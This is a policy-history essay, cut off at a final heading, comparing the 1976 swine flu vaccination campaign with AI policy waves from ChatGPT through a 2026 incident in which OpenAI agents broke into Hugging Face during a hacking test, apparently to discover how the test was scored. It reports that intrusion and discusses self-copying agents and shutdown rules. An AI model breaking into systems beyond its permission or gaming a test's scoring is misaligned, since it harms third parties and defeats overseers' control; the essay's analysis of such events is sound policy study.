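In February 1976 the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) identified a swine influenza virus in samples from army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey. More than 200 recruits had caught it from one another. The illness was mild apart from one or two deaths, according to *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics*, and health officials found no cases in the surrounding towns. The virus still caused alarm because it resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and because there was some evidence that pandemics came in cycles (Gaydos, Top and colleagues, 2006, *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976*).

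*Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) describes the decisions that followed. Sencer was the CDC director who proposed the programme, so the article partly defends his own advice. On 10 March, a committee of vaccine experts noted that people under 50 had no antibodies to the virus and that, unusually, there was time to make a vaccine before the next flu season. The committee had to decide quickly because manufacturers, who grew the vaccine in fertilised eggs, had just finished their annual production. If they slaughtered their roosters as usual, they could not start again for months. One member wanted to stockpile the vaccine and wait, but the committee recommended vaccinating the population.

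A memo of 13 March argued that the government "can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". President Ford announced the campaign on 24 March alongside Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, the developers of the polio vaccines. By mid-April Congress had provided $137 million. The government had reached costly action on the four-step scale within about 65 days of the laboratory's finding.

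Then the manufacturers refused to release the vaccine unless the government accepted liability for side effects. The government gave in, and Sencer and Millar believe the public took this as a sign that something was wrong with the vaccine. Vaccination began in October and reached about 45 million people in ten weeks. Doctors began reporting Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, among vaccinated people. *Vaccine Hesitancy* gives the increase as about one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or some 450 cases, although later studies had conflicting results about the link. Nobody outside Fort Dix had caught the virus. Officials suspended the campaign on 16 December and never resumed vaccination against swine flu. In February 1977 a new health secretary dismissed Sencer.

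The absence of an epidemic doesn't prove that the decision was wrong when it was made in March. Suppose that vaccinating in advance would have saved 10,000 lives in a pandemic, and that one in twenty of the 450 extra cases was fatal, or about 23 deaths. If *p* is the probability of a pandemic, vaccination saves lives on average when 10,000*p* is greater than 23, or when *p* is above 0.23%. The probability must be higher for vaccinating in advance to be better than stockpiling the vaccine. Suppose the stockpile would have saved 8,000 of the 10,000, because doctors could have started vaccinating at the first outbreak. Compared with the stockpile, vaccinating in advance saves 2,000 more lives if the pandemic comes and causes 23 more deaths if it doesn't, so it is better only when 2,000*p* exceeds 23(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above about 1.1%.

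Experts could reasonably have thought the risk was higher than that in March. By December, after ten months without a case outside the base, a higher estimate was much harder to defend. The virologist Edwin Kilbourne, who had advised Ford, argued in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century* that his call for immediate vaccination was based on the science available. That is a good defence of making the vaccine, but a much weaker one of giving it to tens of millions of people before anyone else fell ill. Sencer and Millar also concede that the campaign was harder to change or stop because it had been made a presidential initiative.

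### What decides the direction

Two theories from political science help explain why one alarm leads to restraint and another to a race. The first is securitisation, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in 1998. In their account, someone with authority describes a thing as a threat to the survival of something people value, such as a nation. If the relevant audience agrees, leaders can take exceptional measures that ordinary politics would not permit. Without that acceptance, as E-International Relations explains, the attempt is only a "securitising move". The theory's founders regarded exceptional measures as a failure of normal politics, and Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) stresses that they can be excessive and escape legal control.

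Boin, 't Hart and McConnell, in *Crisis exploitation* (2009), focus more on the dispute that follows an event. Officials and their critics offer competing accounts of how serious it was, who was responsible and what should change. Both sides want to avoid blame, gain political strength and advance policies they already favoured. The event itself doesn't determine which account prevails, so similar accidents can end a minister's career in one country and lead to a larger budget for her counterpart in another.

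Suppose an AI agent shuts down the cargo system of an American port for three days. Some politicians say the threat is AI that nobody can control, while others say it is China, which could use such agents on purpose. The theories predict the following in this case.

| Theory | If the threat is the technology | If the threat is the rival state |
|---|---|---|
| Securitisation | If the audience accepts the threat, exceptional limits on developers, such as a halt or emergency inspections | If the audience accepts the threat, exceptional support for developers, such as subsidies, secrecy and exemptions from ordinary rules |
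| Crisis exploitation | Critics of the industry blame weak oversight and revive their existing bills, while companies call the failure an isolated fault | Politicians accuse one another of letting the country fall behind, and companies present the funding and deregulation they already wanted as defence |

Warnings about a rival are often more persuasive than warnings about the technology itself. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) argues that people resist abstract warnings about technology they know from direct experience. Someone who uses a chatbot every day to write letters has reason to doubt that it threatens civilisation, but has no comparable experience of a Chinese military system. The paper cites American visa limits on Chinese AI researchers as an example of successful securitisation.

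The political scientist Nathan Sears applied the idea of securitisation to threats to all of humanity. His dissertation, summarised on the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, examined attempts to control atomic energy in the 1940s, the Biological Weapons Convention and AI. No world authority can act for humanity, so the outcome depends on whether the great powers agree. Sears argued that they fail to agree when they fear each other more than the common threat. He thought that which fear is stronger depends on the balance of power between states, which domestic groups can sway opinion, and what leaders believe. *Against Aschenbrenner* uses his theory to criticise the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner for treating AI as a matter of American national security, and warns that such framing often makes the danger worse.

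Rivals can still agree on a shared danger, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. But the United States had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, partly because it saw little military use for them, and the Soviet Union secretly kept its programme. Frontier AI has far more obvious economic and military value, so countries would lose much more by giving it up.

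Sputnik fits crisis exploitation somewhat better than securitisation, because Congress debated the new agencies and passed the education law through its usual procedures, and Eisenhower's opponents used the satellite against him. Securitisation better explains why the public accepted such large sums. Predicting the form of a response with either theory requires some knowledge of the country. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), which compares the United States, the European Union and China, finds that the impulse to treat AI as a security threat is global but that institutions turn it into different measures. China, for example, treats AI threats as challenges to social stability and national development, and responds with broad, state-led regulation.

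Both theories are easy to apply once the result is known, and Sabatier made the same complaint about policy windows. Observers can reduce the problem by recording, in the first week of an alarm, whether leaders named a technology or a country as the threat. By that measure, American policy in 2025 tended to treat a rival country as the threat. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that talk of foreign adversaries, as in Vice President Vance's speech at the Paris AI summit, turned questions with several legitimate answers into a choice between national survival and defeat.

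### Preparing for the last disaster

Even a well-directed response can be too narrow. In 2015 Nick Beckstead, a researcher on catastrophic risks, warned of the "overspecificity" of reactions to warning shots. He observed that people often cite the 1918 influenza pandemic as a reason to prepare for new diseases, but that it did much less to make anyone prepare for nuclear war. He doubted that a worse pandemic would have changed this.

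Precedents from the same field can still leave officials unprepared, as they did in the 1976 swine flu campaign. The CDC compared the new virus with the pandemics of 1957 and 1968, and a member of the health secretary's staff cited 1918 in a memo to the White House. These precedents left officials better prepared for a fast-spreading virus and a vaccine shortage than for a dispute over liability, a rare side effect or a virus that disappeared. Similarly, after an AI agent breaks into a company's network, a legislature might require stronger barriers around cybersecurity tests but add no rules for the agents that AI developers use in their own research.

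Narrow lessons can still help when the next danger is similar enough. Countries that had suffered from SARS, for example, generally did better against COVID-19. But it is much less clear which past AI incident will resemble a serious loss of control.

### Whether fast AI laws would overshoot

Londono (2026) warns in the Cato Institute article *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity* that members of the Congress elected in November 2026 want "heavy-handed" regulation of AI. Londono expects that any bill will have to survive a veto from a White House that prefers light regulation, and sees a chance for a milder law that addresses the main concerns without sacrificing innovation.

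Rapid regulation could go wrong in several ways, which are stronger reasons for caution than the benefits of innovation. Nobody yet knows which safeguards will work on more capable models, so a law that prescribes one method could make companies spend money on the wrong protection. A law that covers only models trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power could soon miss dangerous models that need less. Large companies can pay for lawyers and audits more easily than their smaller competitors, so costly rules may also entrench the firms they are supposed to restrain. Institutions created during an alarm tend to survive it, as Downs observed, even if the alarm was mistaken. A visible false alarm could also make people less likely to believe the next warning.

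Some people fear delay more than overreaction. Despite what happened to their programme, Sencer and Millar conclude that officials should risk doing too much rather than too little when people could die. Delay can also remove options. David Collingridge's dilemma is that people can change a technology most easily when it is new, but at that stage they know little about its effects. By the time they understand the harm, too many people depend on the technology for it to be changed easily.

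*My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in* applies this to nuclear weapons. In 1945 and 1946 leading scientists called for international control of atomic energy, but President Truman was only half persuaded and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people accepted how dangerous the weapons were, governments had built their defence around them. The annual risk of nuclear war may be low, so each government is tempted to leave the problem to its successor, but a 1% annual risk would add up to about a 39% chance of war over fifty years. AI could follow a similar course as businesses and armies come to rely on it, and companies cannot recall a model once its weights are public.

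The case for caution is convincing against permanent bans and detailed technical requirements that a legislature adopts within weeks of an incident, but weak against rules on reporting incidents, keeping records and allowing outside tests. These rules cost little by comparison, a later legislature can repeal them, and they produce the evidence that opponents of stricter laws say is missing. Stricter measures could follow the model of the vaccine stockpile rejected in 1976. A legislature could now create a power to halt a dangerous type of model, specify the evidence that would activate it, and set a date when it expires unless renewed. As with the vaccine, this works only if officials can use the power faster than the danger spreads. An agent that copies itself to computers in several countries within hours might leave them too little time.

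## The first AI wave: from ChatGPT to the reversal of 2025

Governments first tried to apply reporting duties and safety tests to frontier AI in 2023, after OpenAI's ChatGPT made the technology familiar to millions of people. No disaster had prompted them. By the end of 2025, the US government had cancelled its main measure, the EU had binding rules in force, and California had adopted a law that grew out of a bill its governor had vetoed.

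### Washington before ChatGPT

*Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) examined 63 documents from 2016 to 2020 that the federal government had collected as its key texts on AI strategy. Schiff counted the focusing events in them, defining the term more broadly than Birkland to include technical advances and victories at games. Forty documents mentioned an economic, military or technical event. Only ten mentioned a scandal, disaster or protest, and such events made up about 4% of all mentions. The documents hardly mentioned the biased facial recognition, wrongful arrests and self-driving car crashes that newspapers had reported, or the warnings of Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk.

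Ethics came up in 57 of the 63 documents but was the dominant theme in only 12, while innovation was in 40. Officials often valued ethics as a way to win the public's trust so that people would adopt AI. The problem they mentioned most often was that the country might fail to realise AI's benefits. Their four most common solutions, 53% of the total, were cooperation (mostly between government and industry), research and adoption, access to data, and training for workers.

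Schiff coded the documents alone. Most came from executive agencies, so they may not reflect legislators' concerns. They still show that American officials had many plans for promoting AI ready in Kingdon's policy stream, and few for restricting it. The closest thing to a safety rule was a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, which Congress had already told the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write. The institute published it in January 2023.

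### A focusing event without a disaster

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, which is day 0 in the counts below. The release was sudden and unusual, and the public and policymakers learned of it at the same time, as Birkland's criteria require. It did no immediate harm to any particular community, so at most it met his alternative condition of revealing that greater harm was possible later. But people could try ChatGPT themselves. It had 100 million users within two months, according to The Option Space, the newsletter that proposed the five conditions for an international agreement.

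*Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025) examined 3.8 million Twitter messages about ChatGPT from 1.6 million people in the two months after its release. It used a language model to classify each message as positive, neutral or negative, and to infer users' occupations and countries from their profiles. About 31% of messages were positive and 51% neutral. People in jobs that required programming skills tended to join the discussion early, while those who wrote for a living tended to join later and were less likely to be positive. On 10 December 2022, for example, many authors and editors reacted angrily to a user who had published a children's book made with AI tools.

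The discussion grew more critical over time, mainly because sceptics joined it. If 40 of 100 people discussing ChatGPT approve of it, and another 100 join of whom only 20 approve, approval falls from 40% to 30% although nobody has changed their mind. Rauchfleisch and colleagues found that people who joined later had less positive average scores. This is good evidence that the newcomers were more sceptical, but weaker evidence that early users kept their opinions, because averaging all of someone's messages can hide a change of mind.

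OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a free "research preview", and its staff later said the response had surprised them. The working paper therefore probably overstates the company's planning when it describes the launch as a carefully staged media event. Twitter users are also unrepresentative of the public, and the study measures only discussion, the first step on the four-step scale.

### Attention that kept growing

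News coverage of AI rose steeply after ChatGPT's launch. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) examines articles from 18 popular English-language news sites for the six months before and after the launch. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, and the share that touched on danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. The number of articles touching on danger therefore rose from about 50 a month to about 377. It would still have reached about 317 if the share had not changed, so most of the increase came from the growth in AI coverage generally.

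The tone changed too. Two people independently classified 400 sentences that contained language about danger. They judged AI to be the source in about a third of the sentences from before the launch and about two-thirds of those after it. Ryazanov and colleagues found the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages, so the growth could be somewhat overstated.

Coverage was still rising in the third month after ChatGPT's release. *Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges* (2023) counted 748 headlines about ChatGPT and AI in December 2022 and 2,716 in February 2023, when Microsoft added OpenAI's technology to its search engine. New products repeatedly renewed public interest, as a second event does in the calculation of how long attention lasts.

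Legislators' interest lasted much longer. Congressional hearings on AI had 18 witnesses in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's annual survey, the *AI Index Report 2026*. The previous edition, *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, found that mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries rose from 1,557 in 2023 to 1,889 in 2024. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) found that AI's share of speech in 33 parliaments rose from 1.06% in 2023 to 1.70% in 2026, while the share of AI debate that was about work rose from 18% to 34%.

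These figures do not fit the fourth stage of Downs's cycle, in which interest in a problem declines. But none of the legislative series separates catastrophic risk from other subjects, so attention to loss of control could have fallen while legislators talked more about AI and jobs.

### From the pause letter to Bletchley

| Day | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 112 | 22 March 2023 | The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, publishes an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models |
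| 167 | 16 May | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testifies before a Senate subcommittee |
| 181 | 30 May | Researchers and company leaders publish a one-sentence statement on the risk of human extinction |
| 233 | 21 July | Seven AI companies make voluntary safety commitments to the White House |
| 334 | 30 October | President Biden signs an executive order on AI |
| 336 | 1 November | The first AI Safety Summit opens at Bletchley Park in England |
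| 373 | 8 December | EU negotiators reach a political agreement on the AI Act |

No major laboratory paused, but the letter and the statement may have mattered more for making it common knowledge that prominent people in the field were worried. The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected AI researchers. After that, an official could mention extinction without seeming eccentric. Other experts thought the emphasis was wrong. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) describes how Timnit Gebru and other researchers replied to the pause letter by calling for attention to concrete, short-term risks.

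At the May hearing Altman proposed a new agency to license the most capable models. This was the strictest proposal, and it lost support during 2023, the year with the most witnesses. Chamber of Progress' *Tech group uses AI to analyze AI hearing testimony from lawmakers* (2023) covers 28 hearings and reports that Congress began the year discussing a new agency and ended it discussing rules for particular sectors and harms. Chamber of Progress represents technology companies, which had reason to welcome the change, but its account is consistent with the outcome, since Congress created no such agency.

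In July the companies promised to test models before release, share information about risks and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. They faced no specific penalty for breaking these promises. Biden's order went further, using the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and to share the results of their safety tests. As with the pipeline rules of 2021, the government could act within a year because it did not need a new law.

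At Bletchley, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. The declaration did not oblige them to do anything. Britain and the United States also announced safety institutes, government bodies that test models and study their risks. Stanford HAI reports that at a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, governments pledged to create more.

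### What ChatGPT changed in the AI Act

The European Commission's draft of April 2021 mainly regulated uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. National governments began discussing such rules later that year and included some in the joint position they adopted on 6 December 2022. ChatGPT had been released only six days earlier, too recently to have been the reason.

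ChatGPT had more influence on the stricter rules that followed. On 14 June 2023, 196 days after its release, the European Parliament voted for specific duties on developers of large general-purpose models. In November, France, Germany and Italy objected and asked for codes of conduct instead. Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were young companies that hoped to compete with the American developers. The December compromise requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it, with some exceptions for open models. Providers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, reduce "systemic risks" and report serious incidents.

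If we count only changes to what was already planned, ChatGPT deserves some credit for the EU AI Act's rules on the most capable models and little for the rest of the act. The act entered into force on 1 August 2024, 610 days after ChatGPT's release. The duties for general-purpose models began to apply a year later, on day 976.

### The reversal

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered AI models costing more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. The state could have sued them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, arguing that it singled out the largest models even though smaller ones could be just as dangerous.

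President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office and 448 days after Biden signed it. According to Stanford HAI, he issued a new order three days later that directed agencies to suspend or rescind measures taken under the old one if they conflicted with his policy of American dominance in AI. The Republican Party's July 2024 platform had promised the repeal. The reversal therefore followed a change in what Kingdon called the politics stream, rather than boredom with AI.

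On the day of the revocation, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best on several tests. A week later the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, because investors feared that AI companies would need fewer of its chips. The American investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". R1 came too late to influence the revocation, but it gave opponents of regulation a vivid example of the rival they had been warning about.

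The next summit took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. France named it the AI Action Summit, dropping the word "safety" that Britain had used. Stanford HAI reports that the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign a declaration on inclusive and ethical AI that 60 countries supported. Their reasons differed. Vice President Vance warned against excessive regulation, while the British government said that the text lacked practical detail on global governance and did not address national security enough. The European Commission was also changing course, and on 11 February it announced that it would withdraw a proposed law on liability for damage caused by AI.

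### What survived

The table places the main results on the four-step scale and applies the two-year check.

| Result | Highest step | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | 1. Attention | No major laboratory had paused |
| Senate hearing | 2. Official agenda | Congress had passed no general law on AI safety |
| Companies' commitments and the Bletchley declaration | 3. Voluntary commitment | Still unenforceable |
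| Biden's executive order | 4. Binding or costly action | Revoked |
| Britain's safety institute | 4. Binding or costly action | Still operating, as the AI Security Institute |
| EU rules on general-purpose models | 4. Binding or costly action | Still law |
| SB 1047 | 2. Official agenda | Vetoed, but partly revived in SB 53 |
| SB 53 | 4. Binding or costly action | Provisional until September 2027 |

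By this measure, Biden's order was a brief alarm, while the British institute and the EU rules were mobilisations. The American safety institute also survived, but in June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and narrowed its mission. The EU example is weaker because the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the act's rules on high-risk uses, although the duties for general-purpose models already applied.

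American states passed more AI laws as the federal government withdrew. Stanford HAI counts 49 state laws on AI in 2023, 131 in 2024 and 150 in 2025. *2025 State of State AI Policy*, by the legislation-tracking firm MultiState, gives lower totals of 99 for 2024 and 144 for 2025. The counts may differ partly because Stanford includes only laws that contain the words "artificial intelligence". Neither count measures how strict the laws are. The 2025 total includes a Montana law that protects the right to use computing power. Many other state laws deal with deepfakes, chatbots or discrimination and have little to do with loss of control.

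The Senate's 99–1 vote on 1 July 2025 protected these laws from a ten-year moratorium. The vote has no step of its own on the scale because it imposed no new duty. It is also weak evidence that senators feared frontier AI, because many wanted to keep state laws on child safety and deepfakes, and Republican governors objected to losing their states' powers. Akin's *AI Hearings* (2025) describes a House hearing in September on whether federal law should override state rules. In December Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Stanford HAI notes that the order also tied some federal funding to states' willingness to avoid conflicting laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the future of the state laws depended on Congress and the courts.

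In California, meanwhile, Newsom had asked a group of experts for advice on frontier AI after vetoing SB 1047. They reported on 17 June 2025, warning of "irreversible harms" and recommending transparency and protection for whistleblowers. He signed SB 53 on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto. It requires large developers to publish their safety protocols, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. It leaves out SB 1047's requirements that developers undergo outside audits and be able to shut a model down.

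### Why the EU kept binding rules

Unlike the United States, the EU already had a draft law when ChatGPT appeared. If the Commission had instead published its first draft on the day of the launch, and the law had taken as long to enter into force as the real one did, about three years and three months, it would have entered into force in March 2026, more than a year after the Paris summit. The negotiators would have been working on it while DeepSeek was in the news and the Commission was withdrawing its liability proposal. They might still have agreed on something, but probably not the rules they adopted in 2024.

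The form of the measures also mattered, because Trump could revoke an executive order with a signature. The AI Act could be repealed only if the Commission proposed it and the European Parliament and a large majority of national governments agreed. Congress could have given American rules similar protection by passing a law, but laws are hard to pass for the same reasons they are hard to repeal. A House task force and a Senate working group published recommendations in 2024, according to K&L Gates' *Committees on Capitol Hill Continue Debate on Future of Emerging Technologies* (2025). The Federal Bar Association reported the following year that Congress had not addressed most of the task forces' recommendations.

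The United States also had a stronger economic reason than Europe to avoid strict rules. Most leading AI companies are American, so such rules threatened more investment and profit there. The French and German objections of November 2023 support this economic explanation, because both governments became more sceptical of binding rules once they had promising developers of their own to protect.

It is less clear that European politicians were more alarmed. Bruinsma and colleagues examined 74 opinion articles about AI in leading Swedish newspapers up to October 2023. Academics wrote 31 and politicians only 14, and the national parliament was relatively quiet about AI while the EU prepared its law. Sweden is one country, and opinion articles are a narrow measure of political interest. But the case shows that a country can get binding rules without much debate among its own politicians if a body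 above it is already drafting them.

### A brief alarm or preparation for later

The federal government's response to frontier AI risk can fairly be described as "brief alarm." The licensing agency was never created, the reporting duty lasted less than fifteen months, and the safety institute's successor had a narrower purpose. More limited measures did become law, such as the Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025. The act makes publishing intimate images without consent a crime, including AI-generated ones, but it has little to do with loss of control.

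The Option Space takes a more favourable view, arguing that ChatGPT's launch opened a policy window and that many current initiatives, including national AI strategies, trace their origin to it. That claim is too broad, because the AI Act, many national AI strategies and the American framework for managing AI risks were all under way before November 2022. This view also risks treating every failed bill as preparation for the next one, a claim that no evidence could refute. A stricter test is whether a later law reused provisions drafted during the first wave.

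SB 53 passes that test. SB 1047 had already proposed requiring written safety plans and incident reports and protecting whistleblowers, and state senator Scott Wiener sponsored both bills. New York's RAISE Act also requires safety plans and incident reports. The safety institutes are another lasting result, since they trained government staff to test frontier models, which few officials could have done in 2022.

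The stricter proposals did much worse. By the end of 2025, neither the pause nor the licensing agency had become American law, and California had dropped the audits and the shutdown requirement to get a bill its governor would sign. The surviving American proposals mostly required companies to disclose their practices rather than change them.

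## The second AI wave: agent incidents, researchers' warnings and the 2026 elections

No accident prompted the first wave of AI policy. During the second wave, in 2026, AI agents made by OpenAI broke into another company's systems without permission, people who build AI issued public warnings, and candidates in a national election argued about data centres. By early December, AI companies had signed a voluntary accord with the White House and members of Congress had written many bills, but Congress had passed no binding law on the safety of frontier models.

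### From Mythos to the midterms

The sequence began in the spring with Anthropic's new model, Claude Mythos Preview. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures how long a task a model can complete half the time, based on the hours a skilled person would need. It estimated at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview and considered its tests unreliable beyond that length. The estimate alarmed specialists, but the AI bills members of Congress introduced in late April mostly dealt with other matters. CNA's *US lawmakers take on AI chatbots, fraud in new bills* describes one that would let parents read their children's conversations with chatbots. Another, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, supported research and technical standards and followed the advice of an earlier House task force.

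In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. That month, prominent people in the industry signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". It said that society might need the option of buying time to deal with new risks, and that competition made it hard for one company to slow down alone. The Greek news site Insider.gr names Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI among the signatories. On 26 August OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published reports on the Hugging Face attack. METR found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in the test had taken part.

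On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had helped train models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Four days later Amodei published an essay calling for slower development. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with him, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

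| Date | Event | What followed within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Spring | Anthropic presents Claude Mythos Preview | Members of Congress introduce bills on chatbots, research and standards |
| 16 and 21 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack, then OpenAI admits its agents' part | House members introduce the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act |
| July | Researchers and executives sign "Pacing the Frontier" | The companies agree on no joint slowdown |
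| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research report on the attack | Two House members announce the Stop Rogue AI Act, and Senator Josh Hawley opens an investigation of OpenAI |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns | Senators negotiate a safety bill, then reach a standstill |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes his essay | AI shares fall, President Trump rejects new rules, and six companies sign the White House accord |
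| 23 September | Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman brief the UN Security Council | The United States and China announce their channel for AI incidents, after a separate meeting of their presidents |
| 29 September | Trump and six companies sign the accord | Trump chooses Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force" |
| 3 November | Democrats win both houses of Congress | The Senate advances a bill on data centres and energy, and House members form an AI safety caucus |

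The 30-day periods overlap heavily in September. A bill announced on the 15th, for example, would fall within a month of the August reports, the resignation and the essay, so its date alone could not show which had prompted it. The reasons that the politicians and their staff gave are better evidence.

### Why a resignation may have moved senators more than an attack

In the House, Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). In the Senate, Coxon's resignation seems to have mattered more than the attack. Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week. The Republicans John Thune, the majority leader,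 and Ted Cruz were negotiating it with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. People with knowledge of the talks told Gold that the resignation had largely motivated the bill, according to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

That account comes from anonymous sources. Thune and Klobuchar had already taken a similar bill through a committee in the previous Congress, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), so the proposal cannot have come from the resignation, but Coxon gave them a reason to return to it. Other observers credit both the attack and the resignation. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, thinks they did more than anything else to build support in Congress. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups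 wrote to Senate leaders that the summer's incidents and the whistleblowers' accounts together demanded a strong response.

The resignation could have had more effect on senators than the attack itself for several reasons. Congress usually spends August away from Washington, and OpenAI admitted its part in the attack just before that break, while Coxon resigned near the end of it. News of the attack also emerged gradually, with almost six weeks between Hugging Face's first disclosure and the detailed reports. The public and politicians learned of the resignation at the same time, as Birkland's definition of a focusing event requires. Coxon's thread had more than 100 million views within days, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026).

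The resignation was also easier for voters to understand than the agents' attack. METR concluded that the agents had attacked mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked, an unusual motive that is hard to explain. Coxon said the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

He added that many executives and senior researchers chose careful words for the press and admitted their fears only in private. *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, Yeniçağ's Turkish version of the thread, includes this passage. Kuran called this behavior preference falsification, and some of Coxon's colleagues then confirmed it in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) at Anthropic, said the risk from current models was low but put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. Stanciuc (2026), in *An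 Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Hubinger also said Anthropic had no plan yet for the problem. Common Dreams reports that Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, also agreed with Coxon. After that, a senator who raised the danger could cite people whose job was to study it.

Sceptics think campaigners manufactured the reaction. Amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, a partisan newsletter, defends this view and attributes it to the White House adviser David Sacks. It points out that *The Wall Street Journal* published its story 18 minutes before Coxon posted his thread, and that people from three advocacy organisations were the first to share it, all within 15 minutes. Coxon also disclosed no hidden incident. When *WIRED* asked him whether Anthropic was cutting corners, he answered "No, not yet".

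The coordination may well have been real, but it would not be unusual. The policy entrepreneurs Kingdon described prepare for moments like this one, and a small network can start spreading a message but can't make 100 million people look at it. The point about disclosure is stronger, because Coxon gave senators evidence of what insiders believed, which does not establish that those beliefs are correct.

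Resignations have not always had this effect. The News International notes that Geoffrey Hinton, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, all much better known than Coxon, had warned about AI before him. One difference is that Coxon spoke after a summer of incidents. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* mentions cyberattacks by OpenAI and Anthropic models. Coxon called the Hugging Face attack a warning shot and thought it had made agreements between American laboratories more feasible. The attack probably made his warning credible, and he gave senators a simple account of what the attack meant. But the election was also only eight weeks away, and a single case cannot show how much each factor contributed.

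### Laws that were already under way

Several measures began before the summer's events, though they look like responses to them. Illinois signed its law on audits of frontier developers before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) describes the Illinois and New York laws as versions of California's SB 53, which makes them late results of the first wave.

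California legislators introduced two AI safety bills in 2025 and passed them before Coxon resigned. Governor Newsom signed both on 9 September, the day after the resignation. SB 813 tells a state agency to designate independent organisations that will assess the risks of new frontier models by 2028. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors by 2029. The attack did not prompt the bills, though it may have won them some votes in their last weeks. They bring back some of the outside scrutiny that California had dropped from SB 53, but neither requires companies to be able to shut a model down.

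In Congress, the FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft that Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had written in June. The AI Kill Switch Act is more plausibly a response, although two days is very little time to write a bill, and SB 1047 had already proposed a shutdown requirement in 2024. The bill also fits the attack poorly. It applies to systems that companies offer to others and to incidents outside structured tests, whereas OpenAI's agents were using an unreleased model and the break-in began during a test. Broadband Breakfast therefore asks whether the bill would cover a similar incident.

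The clearest new responses were smaller. Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler cited the Hugging Face attack when they announced the Stop Rogue AI Act on 9 September. Their bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidelines for tracking and controlling AI agents. Hawley began his investigation by sending OpenAI a letter with 16 questions about the attack, with answers due by 1 October.

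### Why no federal law followed in the autumn

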